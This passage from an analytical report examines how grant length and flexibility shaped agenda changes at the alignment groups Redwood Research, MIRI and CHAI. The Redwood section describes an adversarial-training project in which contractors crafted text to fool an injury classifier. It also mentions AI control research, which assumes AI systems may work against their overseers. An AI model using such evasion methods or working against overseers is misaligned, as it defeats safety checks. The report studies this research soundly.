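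Researchers may still value long commitments. In the experiment, a longer grant only gave them more time to spend a fixed sum. When a foundation turns a one-year grant into a three-year one, it usually adds two more years of funding. Most of the value to the grantee probably comes from that money and from knowing it will arrive.

Professors also have more financial security, which makes the length of a grant less important to them. Those in the survey earned about $157,000 on average, and only about $25,000 of that depended on outside research funding. They already had an average of $431,000 in guaranteed research money for the next five years and expected to raise another $549,000. At a small alignment nonprofit, the grant may pay everyone's salary, including the director's. Myers and Tham's model predicts that people with less access to other money will care more about duration, and the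 differences they found among professors were consistent with it. Alignment groups with a single funder should therefore value a long commitment more than these averages suggest.

In the same model, risk-averse researchers care more about duration. A funder that hopes to encourage boldness by offering more time and less money, as the NIH did with a new type of grant in 2015, may therefore appeal most to people who want security. Professors who want to take expensive risks may prefer a larger, shorter grant. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design probably affects who applies more than it affects how a given researcher behaves once funded.

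This kind of selection makes it hard to learn from a funder's existing grants. Myers and Tham examined about 222,000 grants awarded to the universities in their survey between 2000 and 2012, and found that each extra year was associated with about $500,000 more in total funding. Comparing long grants with short ones therefore also means comparing better-funded projects with worse-funded ones. Small, long grants would help separate the effect of duration from the effect of funding, but fewer than 1.5% of the grants ran for more than six years and were worth less than $1 million.

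A comparison of alignment organizations would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree. Open Philanthropy preferred to give flexible money to people whose judgement it trusted. If organizations with general support change direction more readily than those with project grants, this may be because the funder chose people it already thought adaptable. The comparison could also be biased the other way, if funders restrict money most tightly when they want an organization to try something new. Comparing the same organization before and after its grant terms change would help, though funders often change the terms in response to some other change.

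### Unrestricted gifts to nonprofits

Research on charities is closer to the case of alignment organizations in one way, because it covers whole organizations with payrolls, boards and reserves. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which studies foundations, has surveyed and interviewed the leaders of nonprofits that received large unrestricted gifts from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. The Ford Foundation commissioned an evaluation of BUILD, its programme of five-year grants that combined flexible money with help strengthening the organizations that received it.

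Both relied heavily on what the grantees reported. Leaders can say reliably whether a gift let them build reserves or stop worrying about payroll. They can say less reliably whether it changed their strategy, because they can't observe what they would have done without it. Those who hope for another grant also have a reason to praise the last one. This research is therefore better evidence about financial health and leaders' experience of flexible money than about whether organizations dropped weak programmes sooner.

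A charity that receives a large gift can start a new programme without closing an old one, and its leaders may fairly describe this as a change of strategy. Suppose it spends $4 million a year on its original programme and adds $1 million for a new one. The original programme's share of the budget falls from 100% to 80%, but it still receives $4 million. An alignment group with a growing budget can likewise add a promising agenda each year while continuing a disappointing one at full size.

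Scott's gifts generally came without a renewal to apply for, so recipients had little reason to protect her opinion of their programmes. An alignment organization on general support from its main funder has more reason to protect that funder's opinion, because it usually hopes for another grant. BUILD's five-year terms are closer to this situation, but BUILD gave organizations help as well as money, so its results can't show what flexible money alone would have done.

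A more useful study would track how much money and staff time each organization devoted to each programme before and after the gift, and compare the changes with those at similar organizations that received nothing. In Scott's later open call, reviewers scored applications from many charities, so the applicants who narrowly missed are a natural comparison group. If the winners closed more of their old programmes than those applicants did, that would be much stronger evidence that unrestricted money speeds up reallocation.

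## Redwood Research: repeated changes of agenda on general support

Redwood Research changed its research agenda at least twice in its first two and a half years, while relying almost entirely on general support from one funder. Its leaders have been unusually open about why. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, who helped to start Redwood, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined in December 2021, spend much of a four-hour conversation on what the laboratory did and what they regret. They recorded it in 2025 and released it in January 2026, so they were judging their decisions of 2021–2023 with hindsight.

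### The grants and the work they paid for

Open Philanthropy made six general support grants to Redwood. Four in 2021 totaled $9.42 million, one in August 2022 provided $10.7 million to cover 18 months, and one in 2023 provided $5.3 million. Coefficient Giving's commitment of more than $70 million over two years came after the changes of agenda described here.

Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, said in 2023 that about a third of this funding went to Constellation, a shared office that Redwood ran. Staff from other AI safety organizations worked there, as did some Open Philanthropy staff. By that estimate, about $13 million of the $20.1 million granted in 2021 and 2022 was for Redwood's own work.

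| When | Money from Open Philanthropy | Research | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | $9.42m over the year | Adversarial training begins | About 6 |
| Late 2021 | | Redwood adds interpretability | 10 in October |
| August 2022 | $10.7m for 18 months | Both agendas continue | About 20 in mid-2022, with interns |
| September 2022 | | Redwood reports that its first project fell well short | |
| December 2022 | | Shlegeris loses confidence in interpretability | |
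| 2023 | $5.3m | Redwood leaves interpretability and takes up a third agenda | 4 by late 2023 |
| February 2024 | The 18 months end | | |

Redwood's mission was broad enough to allow these changes of agenda. In October 2021 it said it aimed to grow into a laboratory that did valuable alignment work nobody else would do. It planned to collect project ideas from researchers across the field and hire people to carry them out. It also listed ways it might fail, including doing its projects well and then finding that they weren't useful.

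### The first agenda

In its first project, Redwood tried to make a language model that continued snippets of fan fiction extremely reliable at avoiding continuations in which somebody got hurt. A second model, the classifier, checked each continuation for injuries. Redwood used adversarial training, in which contractors looked for passages that would fool the classifier and Redwood then trained it on those passages. Redwood hoped to learn from this harmless problem how to stop a much more capable AI from doing something catastrophic even once.

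At first Redwood's whole technical staff worked on its adversarial training project. In late 2021 its leaders decided the project had gone pretty well and split the laboratory between adversarial training and a second agenda. Shlegeris now thinks that judgement was premature.

In September 2022, Redwood's staff reported that the project had fallen well short of its target. Adversarial training hadn't reduced the failure rate on randomly chosen text, and the classifier had failed to learn from roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. At a 50% threshold, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of the contractors' tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although 79% of similar rewrites in its training data were labeled "injurious". One person needed only about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, which the classifier gave a 0.1% chance of containing an injury.

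The staff had several explanations. They had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which produced many borderline cases and few blatant ones. They had updated the model only once while collecting examples with their final tools, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. The task was also a poor stand-in for the danger Redwood cared about, because a model could fail just by not realizing that a sentence described an injury. Given these possible causes, the staff didn't think they had shown that adversarial training couldn't work.

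The project succeeded by academic standards, as its paper was accepted at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. But Redwood's staff concluded that the work had produced much less progress on alignment than they had hoped. A funder that judged renewals by publications might well have paid for more of it.

Redwood didn't stop working on adversarial training straight away. In the same report, they called it one of the most promising routes to preventing catastrophic failures, and they moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised them, later said that they gave up this follow-up work after several months and should have been able to decide to do so after one or two.

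Redwood could have left its first agenda at any time from mid-2021, but it took more than a year to do so. The delay model leaves out the time a grantee takes to recognize bad news. In late 2021, Redwood's leaders saw an unpromising project as a success, and general support does not shorten that kind of delay.

### Into interpretability and out again

The second agenda was interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, had shared unpublished work that made the field look promising. Shlegeris also thought it suited him because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. He now regrets giving that skill so much weight, since he doesn't think it was the one the work most needed.

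Redwood produced one of the better-known papers in the field, which traced how a small language model works out which person a sentence refers to. It also developed a way to score how well an explanation of a network accounts for its behavior. When the staff applied this method to published explanations, the scores were unimpressive. Greenblatt, meanwhile, studied how very small models choose between "is" and "was", and found many overlapping rules of thumb with no simple way to write them down.

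In December 2022 Redwood was running a training programme that brought in 30 to 50 junior people to do interpretability research. During a week's break, Shlegeris reconsidered whether the field deserved so much of Redwood's effort and became much more pessimistic about it. Redwood had already committed to the programme, so it kept devoting some of its money and attention to interpretability after he had begun to doubt it.

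In the first half of 2023 the staff looked for problems where seeing inside a model would give a clear advantage over studying its behaviour. They often found that the simplest methods worked best. By autumn they had settled on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if those systems are working against the people in charge.

Shlegeris says that he and Greenblatt tend to resist redefining a goal after failing to reach it. They had hoped to explain "is" and "was", and when they couldn't, they were annoyed and kept talking about it. He thinks interpretability is still worth doing for other reasons, but he wanted to remember that the original reason had failed. This habit probably raised Redwood's *p*, its chance of acting on bad news, by a lot. But it is the habit of two people, and another group on the same grant might not have it.

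### How much time the terms saved

Shlegeris's doubts came about four months into the 18-month grant. If that money had been a project grant for interpretability, the funder's next scheduled decision would have come in February 2024, about 14 months later. By then Redwood had published its first paper on control. It did so without a new grant and without having to persuade anyone outside the organization that interpretability had disappointed.

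The saving was less than 14 months because Redwood took time to leave interpretability. In March 2023, outside critics reported that Redwood meant to continue this work for no more than another six months. This suggests that it left around September, nine months after the December doubts and about five months before the grant would have run out. If a funder had then needed half a year to investigate before redirecting the money, the saving would have been eleven months.

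The delay model used six months as the time a willing grantee needs to move. If nine months is more realistic, *p* must exceed 1/2, rather than 1/3, for 18-month general support to beat one-year project grants. For three-year general support, the break-even value rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Redwood was small, so larger groups could easily take longer.

A project grant might not have held Redwood back for the whole term, either. Much of its work in early 2023 still involved looking inside models, and a lenient funder could have counted that as interpretability. Redwood's leaders also knew people at Open Philanthropy well and would probably have got permission to change the project if they had asked. The clearest benefit of general support was that they could change their minds before they had a finished case for the next agenda, and they had no such case for much of 2023.

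Individual researchers had this freedom too. In late 2023, when Redwood was promoting control as its main agenda, Greenblatt started a different project because it seemed promising and fairly easy. He had most of its core results after about six weeks of focused work. Shlegeris thinks starting the project was a great decision, although it went against common advice about keeping an organization focused.

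Redwood isn't much use for estimating *p* in general. It abandoned two disappointing agendas without being forced to, but people discuss it because it changed quickly, and groups that quietly continued with a weak agenda are harder to notice.

### What the funder knew in August 2022

Open Philanthropy made its $10.7 million grant about a month before Redwood publicly admitted that its first project had fallen short. Either the funder already knew and was supporting a group it trusted despite the failure, or it renewed its support without knowing the most important news about Redwood's work.

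Open Philanthropy saw more of Redwood's work between renewals than most funders see of a grantee's. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on Redwood's three-person board in October 2021, alongside Thomas and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose ideas shaped much of Redwood's early work. Redwood also named Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, as one of the two people it most often asked for research advice.

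Karnofsky knew about the problems by September. Redwood had at first overstated the project's results, and several people objected. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, Karnofsky's criticism was the most helpful. He also gave detailed feedback on the September report. The public record doesn't show whether he raised his objections before the August grant or whether they influenced it. Open Philanthropy's notice gives no reasons for the renewal.

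The decision could also have been reasonable for a fully informed funder. In August Redwood still believed in adversarial training and had a second agenda under way that looked promising. A funder backing the people more than the project could accept one poor result from a lab barely a year old. Redwood's leaders only came to doubt interpretability later.

Shlegeris says Redwood overstated its results because it was competing with Anthropic for staff and felt it had to look strong and competent. He doesn't attribute this to fear of losing its funder, Open Philanthropy, and says Open Philanthropy's co-founder pushed Redwood towards a more honest account. The close relationship between the two organisations probably made that easier, but it may also have made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge Redwood as strictly as it would judge a stranger.

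The $5.3 million grant is easier to place in the sequence of events, because Shlegeris had already lost confidence in interpretability by 2023. Redwood's second change of direction therefore began before the funder's next decision. It can't have been a response to that decision unless Redwood was anticipating what the funder would want, and nothing in the leaders' account suggests that it was.

The grant also arrived before the previous grant's 18-month term ended. We can infer little about the funder's confidence from its size. It was about half as large as the previous grant, but the notice doesn't state a term, and $5.3 million over nine months would have matched the previous rate of funding almost exactly. Redwood was also shrinking and Open Philanthropy had been raising its funding bar, either of which could explain a smaller grant.

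### The critics and the replies

In March 2023, anonymous critics argued that Redwood had produced too little for the money it had received. They said it had changed direction at least twice in unnecessarily disruptive ways, and that several people lost their jobs each time. They blamed this partly on a lack of senior machine learning researchers. Redwood's most experienced one had spent four years at OpenAI before joining, which the critics considered comparable to having just finished a doctorate.

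The critics thought the failure of the first project was predictable. Hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make models withstand deliberate attacks, with little success, and Redwood had picked an especially hard version of the problem. The critics believed that more reading and more advice from specialists could have saved a lot of time and money.

Steinhardt replied that anyone can tell a story like this about an ambitious project after it fails. He said most machine learning researchers would have called the problem infeasible, but he wouldn't have avoided it for that reason. People had advised him against several of his most successful projects. He thought Redwood had chosen an interesting problem but carried out the work badly. Some of the slowness did come from not knowing the literature, and the team once spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard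 difficulty.

The critics accepted that the choice of problem wasn't the main fault, though they still thought more background research would have helped. Thomas said Redwood had reviewed the literature and talked to experts before starting. Steinhardt, as an adviser, had some stake in the project's reputation, but he concedes a good deal in his reply. He also identifies a more useful lesson for funders, which is that a group can take on a problem it will probably fail to solve as long as it finds out quickly. Shlegeris similarly wishes Redwood had begun with a one-month project, on the assumption that its first attempt would be bad.

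Redwood's leaders partly agree with the critics about senior staff. Redwood had serious talks with two more experienced researchers, Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, and Shlegeris thinks either would have made the larger team work much better. Greenblatt is less sure, noting that Perez knew less about running research in 2022 than he did in 2025.

The critics also objected to Redwood's closeness to its funder, citing Karnofsky's seat on the board and personal relationships between people at Redwood and grantmakers at Open Philanthropy. They doubted that the funder could evaluate Redwood without bias, though they didn't show that these ties made any grant larger. The ties do limit what other organizations can learn from the case. Redwood may have felt free to abandon its agendas partly because its leaders knew the funder's staff personally, and a general support grant wouldn't give another group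 those connections.

The critics still commended Redwood for dropping approaches it thought weren't having enough impact. They said they had seen many other organizations, especially academic laboratories, stick with a single weak agenda, though this was an impression from experience and they gave no count. They also thought Redwood would have needed fewer changes of direction if it had tested its agendas more carefully before hiring for them. Redwood's frequent changes seem to reflect both some skill at recognizing failure and some weakness in choosing what to try.

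### Growth, layoffs and near-dissolution

The changes were so disruptive largely because Redwood had grown before it knew what it wanted to do. In 2021 its leaders planned to double the technical staff every six months. The staff doubled once by January 2022 and almost doubled again by the summer, counting interns. Shlegeris recalls that growing fast seemed natural because plenty of money was available for AI safety and many talented people wanted to work on it.

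Thomas called this the most important error Redwood had made. Karnofsky and Cotra had warned him about it several times, but he worried that waiting for a clearer plan would slow down learning and deny people the chance to contribute. Karnofsky and Cotra may have been right, but general support allowed Redwood to go ahead anyway. A grant that paid for six researchers and made further hiring depend on results would have prevented the problem, but it would also have given the funder a say in how the laboratory ran.

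Most of the staff didn't move from one agenda to the next. Everyone on adversarial training eventually left, and so did some of the people most excited about interpretability. Shlegeris says many of them left partly because they wanted to and partly because he wanted them to. Thomas acknowledged that the rapid growth had contributed to some of them having an unexpectedly bad time. Redwood was down to four full-time staff when it wrote its first control paper, and later to just Shlegeris and Greenblatt.

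Redwood moved its money to the new agenda without most of its people. The change was smaller for the field than it looked from inside the organization, because a researcher who left Redwood to do interpretability elsewhere was still working on it. Redwood also avoided much of the usual loss of quality when researchers change subject, because the two who stayed had been thinking about the broader questions behind control for years. A group that wanted to keep all its staff through such a change would have had to retrain them, and would probably have moved more slowly.

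Losing a promised grant may also explain some of the shrinkage. The FTX Future Fund, a large new donor, had promised Redwood $6.6 million, enough to pay many salaries, but collapsed in late 2022 before paying any of it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt attribute the departures to failed projects, changed priorities and their own growing belief that a smaller team would work better, and don't mention the lost grant as a cause.

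After the control paper, Redwood nearly closed. Its leaders considered dissolving the laboratory and taking jobs at AI companies, because they thought those companies would have to put the ideas into practice. Employees asked how secure their jobs were, and they weren't secure at all, which made it harder to hire and keep people. The leaders eventually decided to continue, and by the time of the recording Redwood had 12 full-time employees. Because Redwood had general support, its leaders could make even this decision themselves. A funder that wanted the control work to continue at an independent laboratory could have argued for it, but an unrestricted grant didn't require Redwood to stay open.

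Several years of flexible money didn't make Shlegeris feel safe about funding. In the podcast he says he would be afraid to spend $1 million on a dataset, even if he thought it was worth far more than that to Open Philanthropy, in case he could have got it for half the price. He says his friends at the funder think he should feel more secure, and he wonders whether he is just being a coward. Redwood had closer ties to its main funder than most grantees do, so leaders who know their funder less well probably worry more about how an expensive mistake would look, and they may be slower to admit that an agenda has failed.

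## Long grants and reserves at MIRI and CHAI

Redwood changed its agenda while a grant was still running. Long-term funding also removes the outside review that comes with renewing a grant, so much depends on how critically an organization's leaders judge their own agenda.

Suppose an agenda has failed and the group's leaders review it at the end of every year. Severe leaders recognize the failure at 60% of reviews and lenient ones at 10%. If they never recognize it, the work stops when the money runs out. With one year's money, both groups waste a year. With three years' money, the severe group wastes about 1.6 years on average and the lenient group about 2.7, so the longer grant adds roughly three times as much wasted time at the lenient group. This is only an illustration, and it leaves out a benefit of the longer grant, which is that leaders can admit a failure without everyone losing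 their salary.

Two of the older alignment organizations, a nonprofit and a university centre, had support of this kind for most of the past decade.

### MIRI's grants from Open Philanthropy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000. In 2013 it turned to full-time technical research, mostly on agent foundations, the search for a mathematical account of how a highly reliable reasoner would work. One research problem was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to prove.

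Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research agenda in 2016. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, mostly computer science professors, assessed recent results that MIRI considered among its best. A programme officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the case for the research. The advisers thought the results were about what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made progress, unless they had far more time to discuss the work.

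Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. It gave even that much partly because it doubted its own assessment of the research, which few people were clearly qualified to judge, and partly because it wanted some researchers in the field to think differently from the rest. It expected to renew the grant after one year and planned a deeper reassessment after two. To renew at that point, it would probably need a stronger case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

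| Award | Amount and term | How Open Philanthropy decided | Share of MIRI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Detailed review, with strong reservations | About a quarter |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | Early renewal after one very positive review | About half |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years, including a top-up that November | A committee set the size | Not stated |
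| February 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | A committee set the size | About 60%, with the rest of the 2019 grant |

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in 2017 partly because of a review by a machine learning researcher with a strong reputation and an interest in AI safety, who admired MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. It had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was as enthusiastic. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now had much stronger grounds for thinking the research had a small chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

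As a result, when the deeper reassessment was due in 2018, a three-year grant was already running. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that the amount came from the combined judgements of its committee for effective altruism support. It used nearly the same words a year later. Neither notice mentions the 2016 conditions.

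MIRI (2020) gives the term of the 2020 grant, which Open Philanthropy's notice omits. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* gives the month and shows that the foundation paid $6,243,750 of the total. The four grants add up to about $14.6 million. In under four years, Open Philanthropy went from funding about a quarter of MIRI's budget to more than half, without reporting that its doubts about the research had gone away.

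### The research fails, and more money arrives

By the time of the larger grants, MIRI had moved its main effort elsewhere. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) announced that MIRI was exploring new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. Its leaders hoped to find a practical way to build advanced AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that train today's neural networks. They kept most of this work private, so a funder could not judge it from publications, and none of the grant notices describes what Open Philanthropy saw of it in confidence.

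In December 2019, MIRI said it had made steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. Two months later, Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI. In December 2020, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

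Soares didn't know whether the problem was the project's execution, the difficulty of the task or the underlying theory. He stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly. He thought the field was working to a deadline, so research that was too slow had to be dropped even if it might have worked eventually. This standard is more demanding than asking whether an agenda still produces results, and a group can apply it without waiting for a clear refutation.

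The judgement came about ten months into a two-year grant, with the next scheduled decision more than a year away. Nothing in MIRI's account suggests that a funder prompted it. MIRI credits part of the change to the pandemic, when many of its researchers moved to rural houses where they lived and worked together. They found they tested important questions sooner and changed course more often.

Some staff soon left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. Others tried to rescue the 2017 directions, and others began different experiments. MIRI also decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter, since it had already received strong support and wanted to make its case to donors once its plans were firmer. It held its next fundraiser five years later.

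MIRI could wait that long because of two gifts in May 2021. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for about $15.6 million. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), it could spend at most $2.5 million of this a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, unexpectedly gave about $4.4 million the day before the announcement.

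MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) compares the capped gift to a multi-year grant. The annual $2.5 million equaled between a third and just under half of MIRI's yearly spending in this period. The cap prevented the kind of rapid hiring that Redwood regretted. But the donor set a schedule for the money and required no review, so the last and largest part became available regardless of what MIRI had done by then.

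MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan while continuing smaller versions of its older research and arguing with other researchers about how bad the outlook was. After ChatGPT came out, politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Its leaders had also lost still more hope that technical work would succeed in time. MIRI (2024) dates its turn to public awareness and governance research to 2023, when it began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

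MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserves at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years. It had earlier expected to fall below two years of reserves, but it spent less than planned and its investments did well. It said it didn't know how many of the funders who had backed its alignment research would pay for the new strategy.

The table shows how long MIRI's money would have lasted at different times. The last two rows use its median budget projection of $8 million for 2026.

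| When | Reserves | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, at Open Philanthropy's review | $2.4–2.6m | A little over a year |
| End of 2024 | $16m | Just over two years |
| End of 2025, without new donations | $10m | 15 months |
| Early 2026, with new donations | About $26m | A little over three years |

The $26 million is $10 million in savings plus the donations that followed. MIRI set out to raise $6 million in December 2025 (MIRI, 2025), but raised about $1.8 million from roughly 350 donors and another $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026).

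### Did the money pay for an orderly change?

One account of these years is that flexible money worked as its defenders hope, letting MIRI admit failure, keep a core of staff and find something it thought more useful. The other account is that MIRI spent for years without having to satisfy a funder, then left the kind of research that donors had given most of the money for.

If the money paid for an orderly change, we would expect MIRI to have dropped the failed work before it was short of cash, told its supporters, and cut its spending while it had no main plan. If the money mainly protected MIRI from scrutiny, we would expect the failed work to have continued after its leaders had good reason to doubt it, and spending to have stayed high while MIRI looked for a new plan. Later donations are also evidence, because we would expect donors who felt that MIRI had spent their money on something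 else to be reluctant to give again.

The record mostly supports the orderly account of MIRI's decision to stop. MIRI gave up its main research before the gifts of 2021, while it still had about a year of committed money from Open Philanthropy, and it announced the decision publicly. It had taken about three years to reach that point, and one year to go from disappointment to stopping. That isn't obviously slow for an attempt to find new foundations for AI, but MIRI kept its work private, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether there were earlier signs of failure.

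Open Philanthropy made four decisions about MIRI's general support between 2016 and early 2020, more often than the terms of the grants required, so the claim that MIRI escaped a funder's test doesn't fit these years very well. In 2016 it had also recorded a serious objection to MIRI's earlier agenda. But it was unwilling to act on its doubts, and it had respectable reasons. It thought its reviewers might be wrong, and a small chance of a very valuable result can justify a grant to a group that most advisers find unconvincing. However, a funder that reasons this way can renew indefinitely, because another year of modest results hardly changes its estimate of that chance.

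This makes the MIRI case a weaker argument for shorter grants than it first appears. A one-year grant in 2018 or 2019 would have given Open Philanthropy another chance to decline, but judging by its notices, it would probably have renewed.

The period from 2021 to 2025 looks different. MIRI's expenses fell about 30%, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, while it searched for a main agenda. It had none for most of 2021 and 2022, but still spent between $10.8 million and $13.1 million over those two years, at least as much as Open Philanthropy gave Redwood in August 2022 for 18 months of work. Some of MIRI's spending paid for continuing research, including a theory of causation and time called finite factored sets, so not all of it was the cost of indecision.

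Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have made another large grant to MIRI when the 2020 money ended. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which already counts Buterin's 2021 gift, credits Open Philanthropy with a total of $15.9 million, only about $1.3 million more than the four grants above. The public documents don't show whether Open Philanthropy refused a request for renewal or MIRI didn't need to ask.

Without the 2021 gifts, MIRI would have had to replace money that had covered about 60% of its budget early in 2022, when it had no plan to show funders. It could have closed, shrunk sharply, or taken up an agenda that funders liked. Under such an agenda, its leaders would probably have been doing research they didn't believe in, since Soares had already written that MIRI's next directions were unlikely to resemble the ones popular elsewhere. The gifts spared them that choice, but also kept researchers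 and donors attached to MIRI for two years in which other groups might have used them better.

The gifts then lasted until 2023, when a change in public opinion made the new strategy look possible. MIRI's leaders hadn't predicted this change, so the runway's benefit here was partly luck. Long-lasting reserves make any organization, including a weak one, more likely to still be around when something useful turns up.

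The donors of 2021 could have known that MIRI was changing direction, because five months earlier it had written in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling back its main research and looking for new approaches. The investor had also given about $1 million in 2017 and now committed for four more years, which seems to show confidence in the people more than support for a particular research programme. This reading fits Buterin's gift less well, since MIRI described it as a contribution to its research.

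Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI supported research and other activities to reduce risks from advanced AI, which would include a campaign to halt dangerous AI development. MIRI therefore probably kept to the terms of its grants even where its later work differed from what its funders had pictured, but this doesn't show whether the funders got what they wanted.

Donors finally had a chance to respond in December 2025, when MIRI held a fundraiser. It raised 57% of its target but was still the most successful in MIRI's history. Previous donors gave 62% of the money from individuals. In early 2026 Moskovitz, whose foundation had funded most of the 2020 grant, gave more than the full amount of that grant. These donations are hard to reconcile with the idea that MIRI's old supporters felt misled.

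It is weaker evidence that the years of searching were well spent. Donors in 2025 were judging the new strategy, including a bestselling book, and didn't have to approve of what MIRI did in 2021. MIRI also gives no reason for Moskovitz's gift and doesn't say that anyone at Coefficient Giving assessed it. A personal donation of this size may have received as much scrutiny as a normal renewal, or far less.

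In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, a potential donor asked for a list of recent outputs and what each had cost. A MIRI employee replied that the organization valued its freedom to try strange things that each had a small chance of working, and that donors who wanted a specific product should send more of their money elsewhere. Another commenter objected that plenty of charities change their projects often and still have to explain to funders which ones succeeded.

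The employee, giving a personal view, considered agent foundations and the book clear successes. The employee also said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This push was probably the end of the 2017 directions. That assessment may be true, but without knowing the costs or what the organization expected beforehand, an outsider can't tell whether the push was a good bet that failed or a bad bet.

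MIRI's own figures suggest that it has moved far from technical alignment research. It expected to spend $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research. The research budget covers most of its governance work, and MIRI describes the technical alignment research it still supports in-house as a small amount.

The money therefore helped MIRI leave a failed agenda, but it didn't produce a new alignment agenda of similar size. If MIRI is right that technical work is too slow to prevent disaster, this was a good use of its freedom. Someone who thinks technical work can still succeed would see the loss of a group of experienced researchers. The case is evidence that long reserves can speed up an exit, but much weaker evidence that they speed up a move from one line of alignment research to a better one.

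### CHAI's two five-year grants

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, had a funding commitment of similar length but a very different structure. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch it under Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of one of the field's standard textbooks. Seven other professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan joined him as co-investigators or collaborators.

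CHAI's proposed agenda centred on getting AI systems to pursue what people value. One method was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from their behaviour. The centre might also study goals that people can only partly define or observe, such as health, and how human inconsistency affects what a machine should infer from behaviour. The agenda also included more philosophical questions about trade-offs between different people's interests and whether values stay stable over time.

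The grant was worth about $1.1 million a year. Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial support soon, and it believed a long commitment would make recruiting easier. Besides research results, it hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would draw researchers into AI safety and make the subject a normal part of computer science.

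Open Philanthropy's written forecast for the CHAI grant gave a 50% chance that two years later CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisers. Neither condition measured whether inverse reinforcement learning was helping with alignment. A centre could meet both without making progress on alignment if it hired well and published respectable work.

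Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists a January 2021 renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. The renewal came about seven months before the first five years were up. The amount includes an April 2024 revision, and the notice doesn't give the original sum. Open Philanthropy said the larger commitment would let CHAI expand its research and student training.

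The 2021 notice lists no research topics, so we can't tell from it whether CHAI's agenda had changed since 2016. The funder renewed its funding to support capacity and training, without publicly tying the money to any particular line of work.

Open Philanthropy still made funding decisions about the centre more often than every five years, because it also made smaller and shorter grants for the centre, many of them through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university groups.

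| Purpose | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI's graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, November 2019 | $200,000 | Two years |
| BERI's continued work with CHAI | $705,000 | Two years, but one for machine learning researchers hired by BERI |
| A computing cluster for CHAI | $1,126,160 | Not stated |
| CHAI's interns | $500,000 at first | Two years |

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records the money for students and postdoctoral researchers. Open Philanthropy reported that BERI's two-year grant followed earlier support in July 2017 and January 2019, and it later added the cluster. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* records the award for interns.

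These additional grants probably gave CHAI some of its most adaptable resources. A computing cluster can serve almost any machine learning project, and a researcher on one-year funding has little commitment to a centre's long-term programme. The grants also gave the funder regular reasons to ask what the centre was doing. But they total only about $2.5 million, compared with $17.5 million for the two core awards, so they could change only a small part of CHAI's work.

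### Telling persistence from entrenchment

A centre may keep an agenda for ten years because it is still the best option or because its people are trained for nothing else. Redwood's critics suspected that the second reason applied to many academic laboratories, but publications and grant notices look much the same in both cases.

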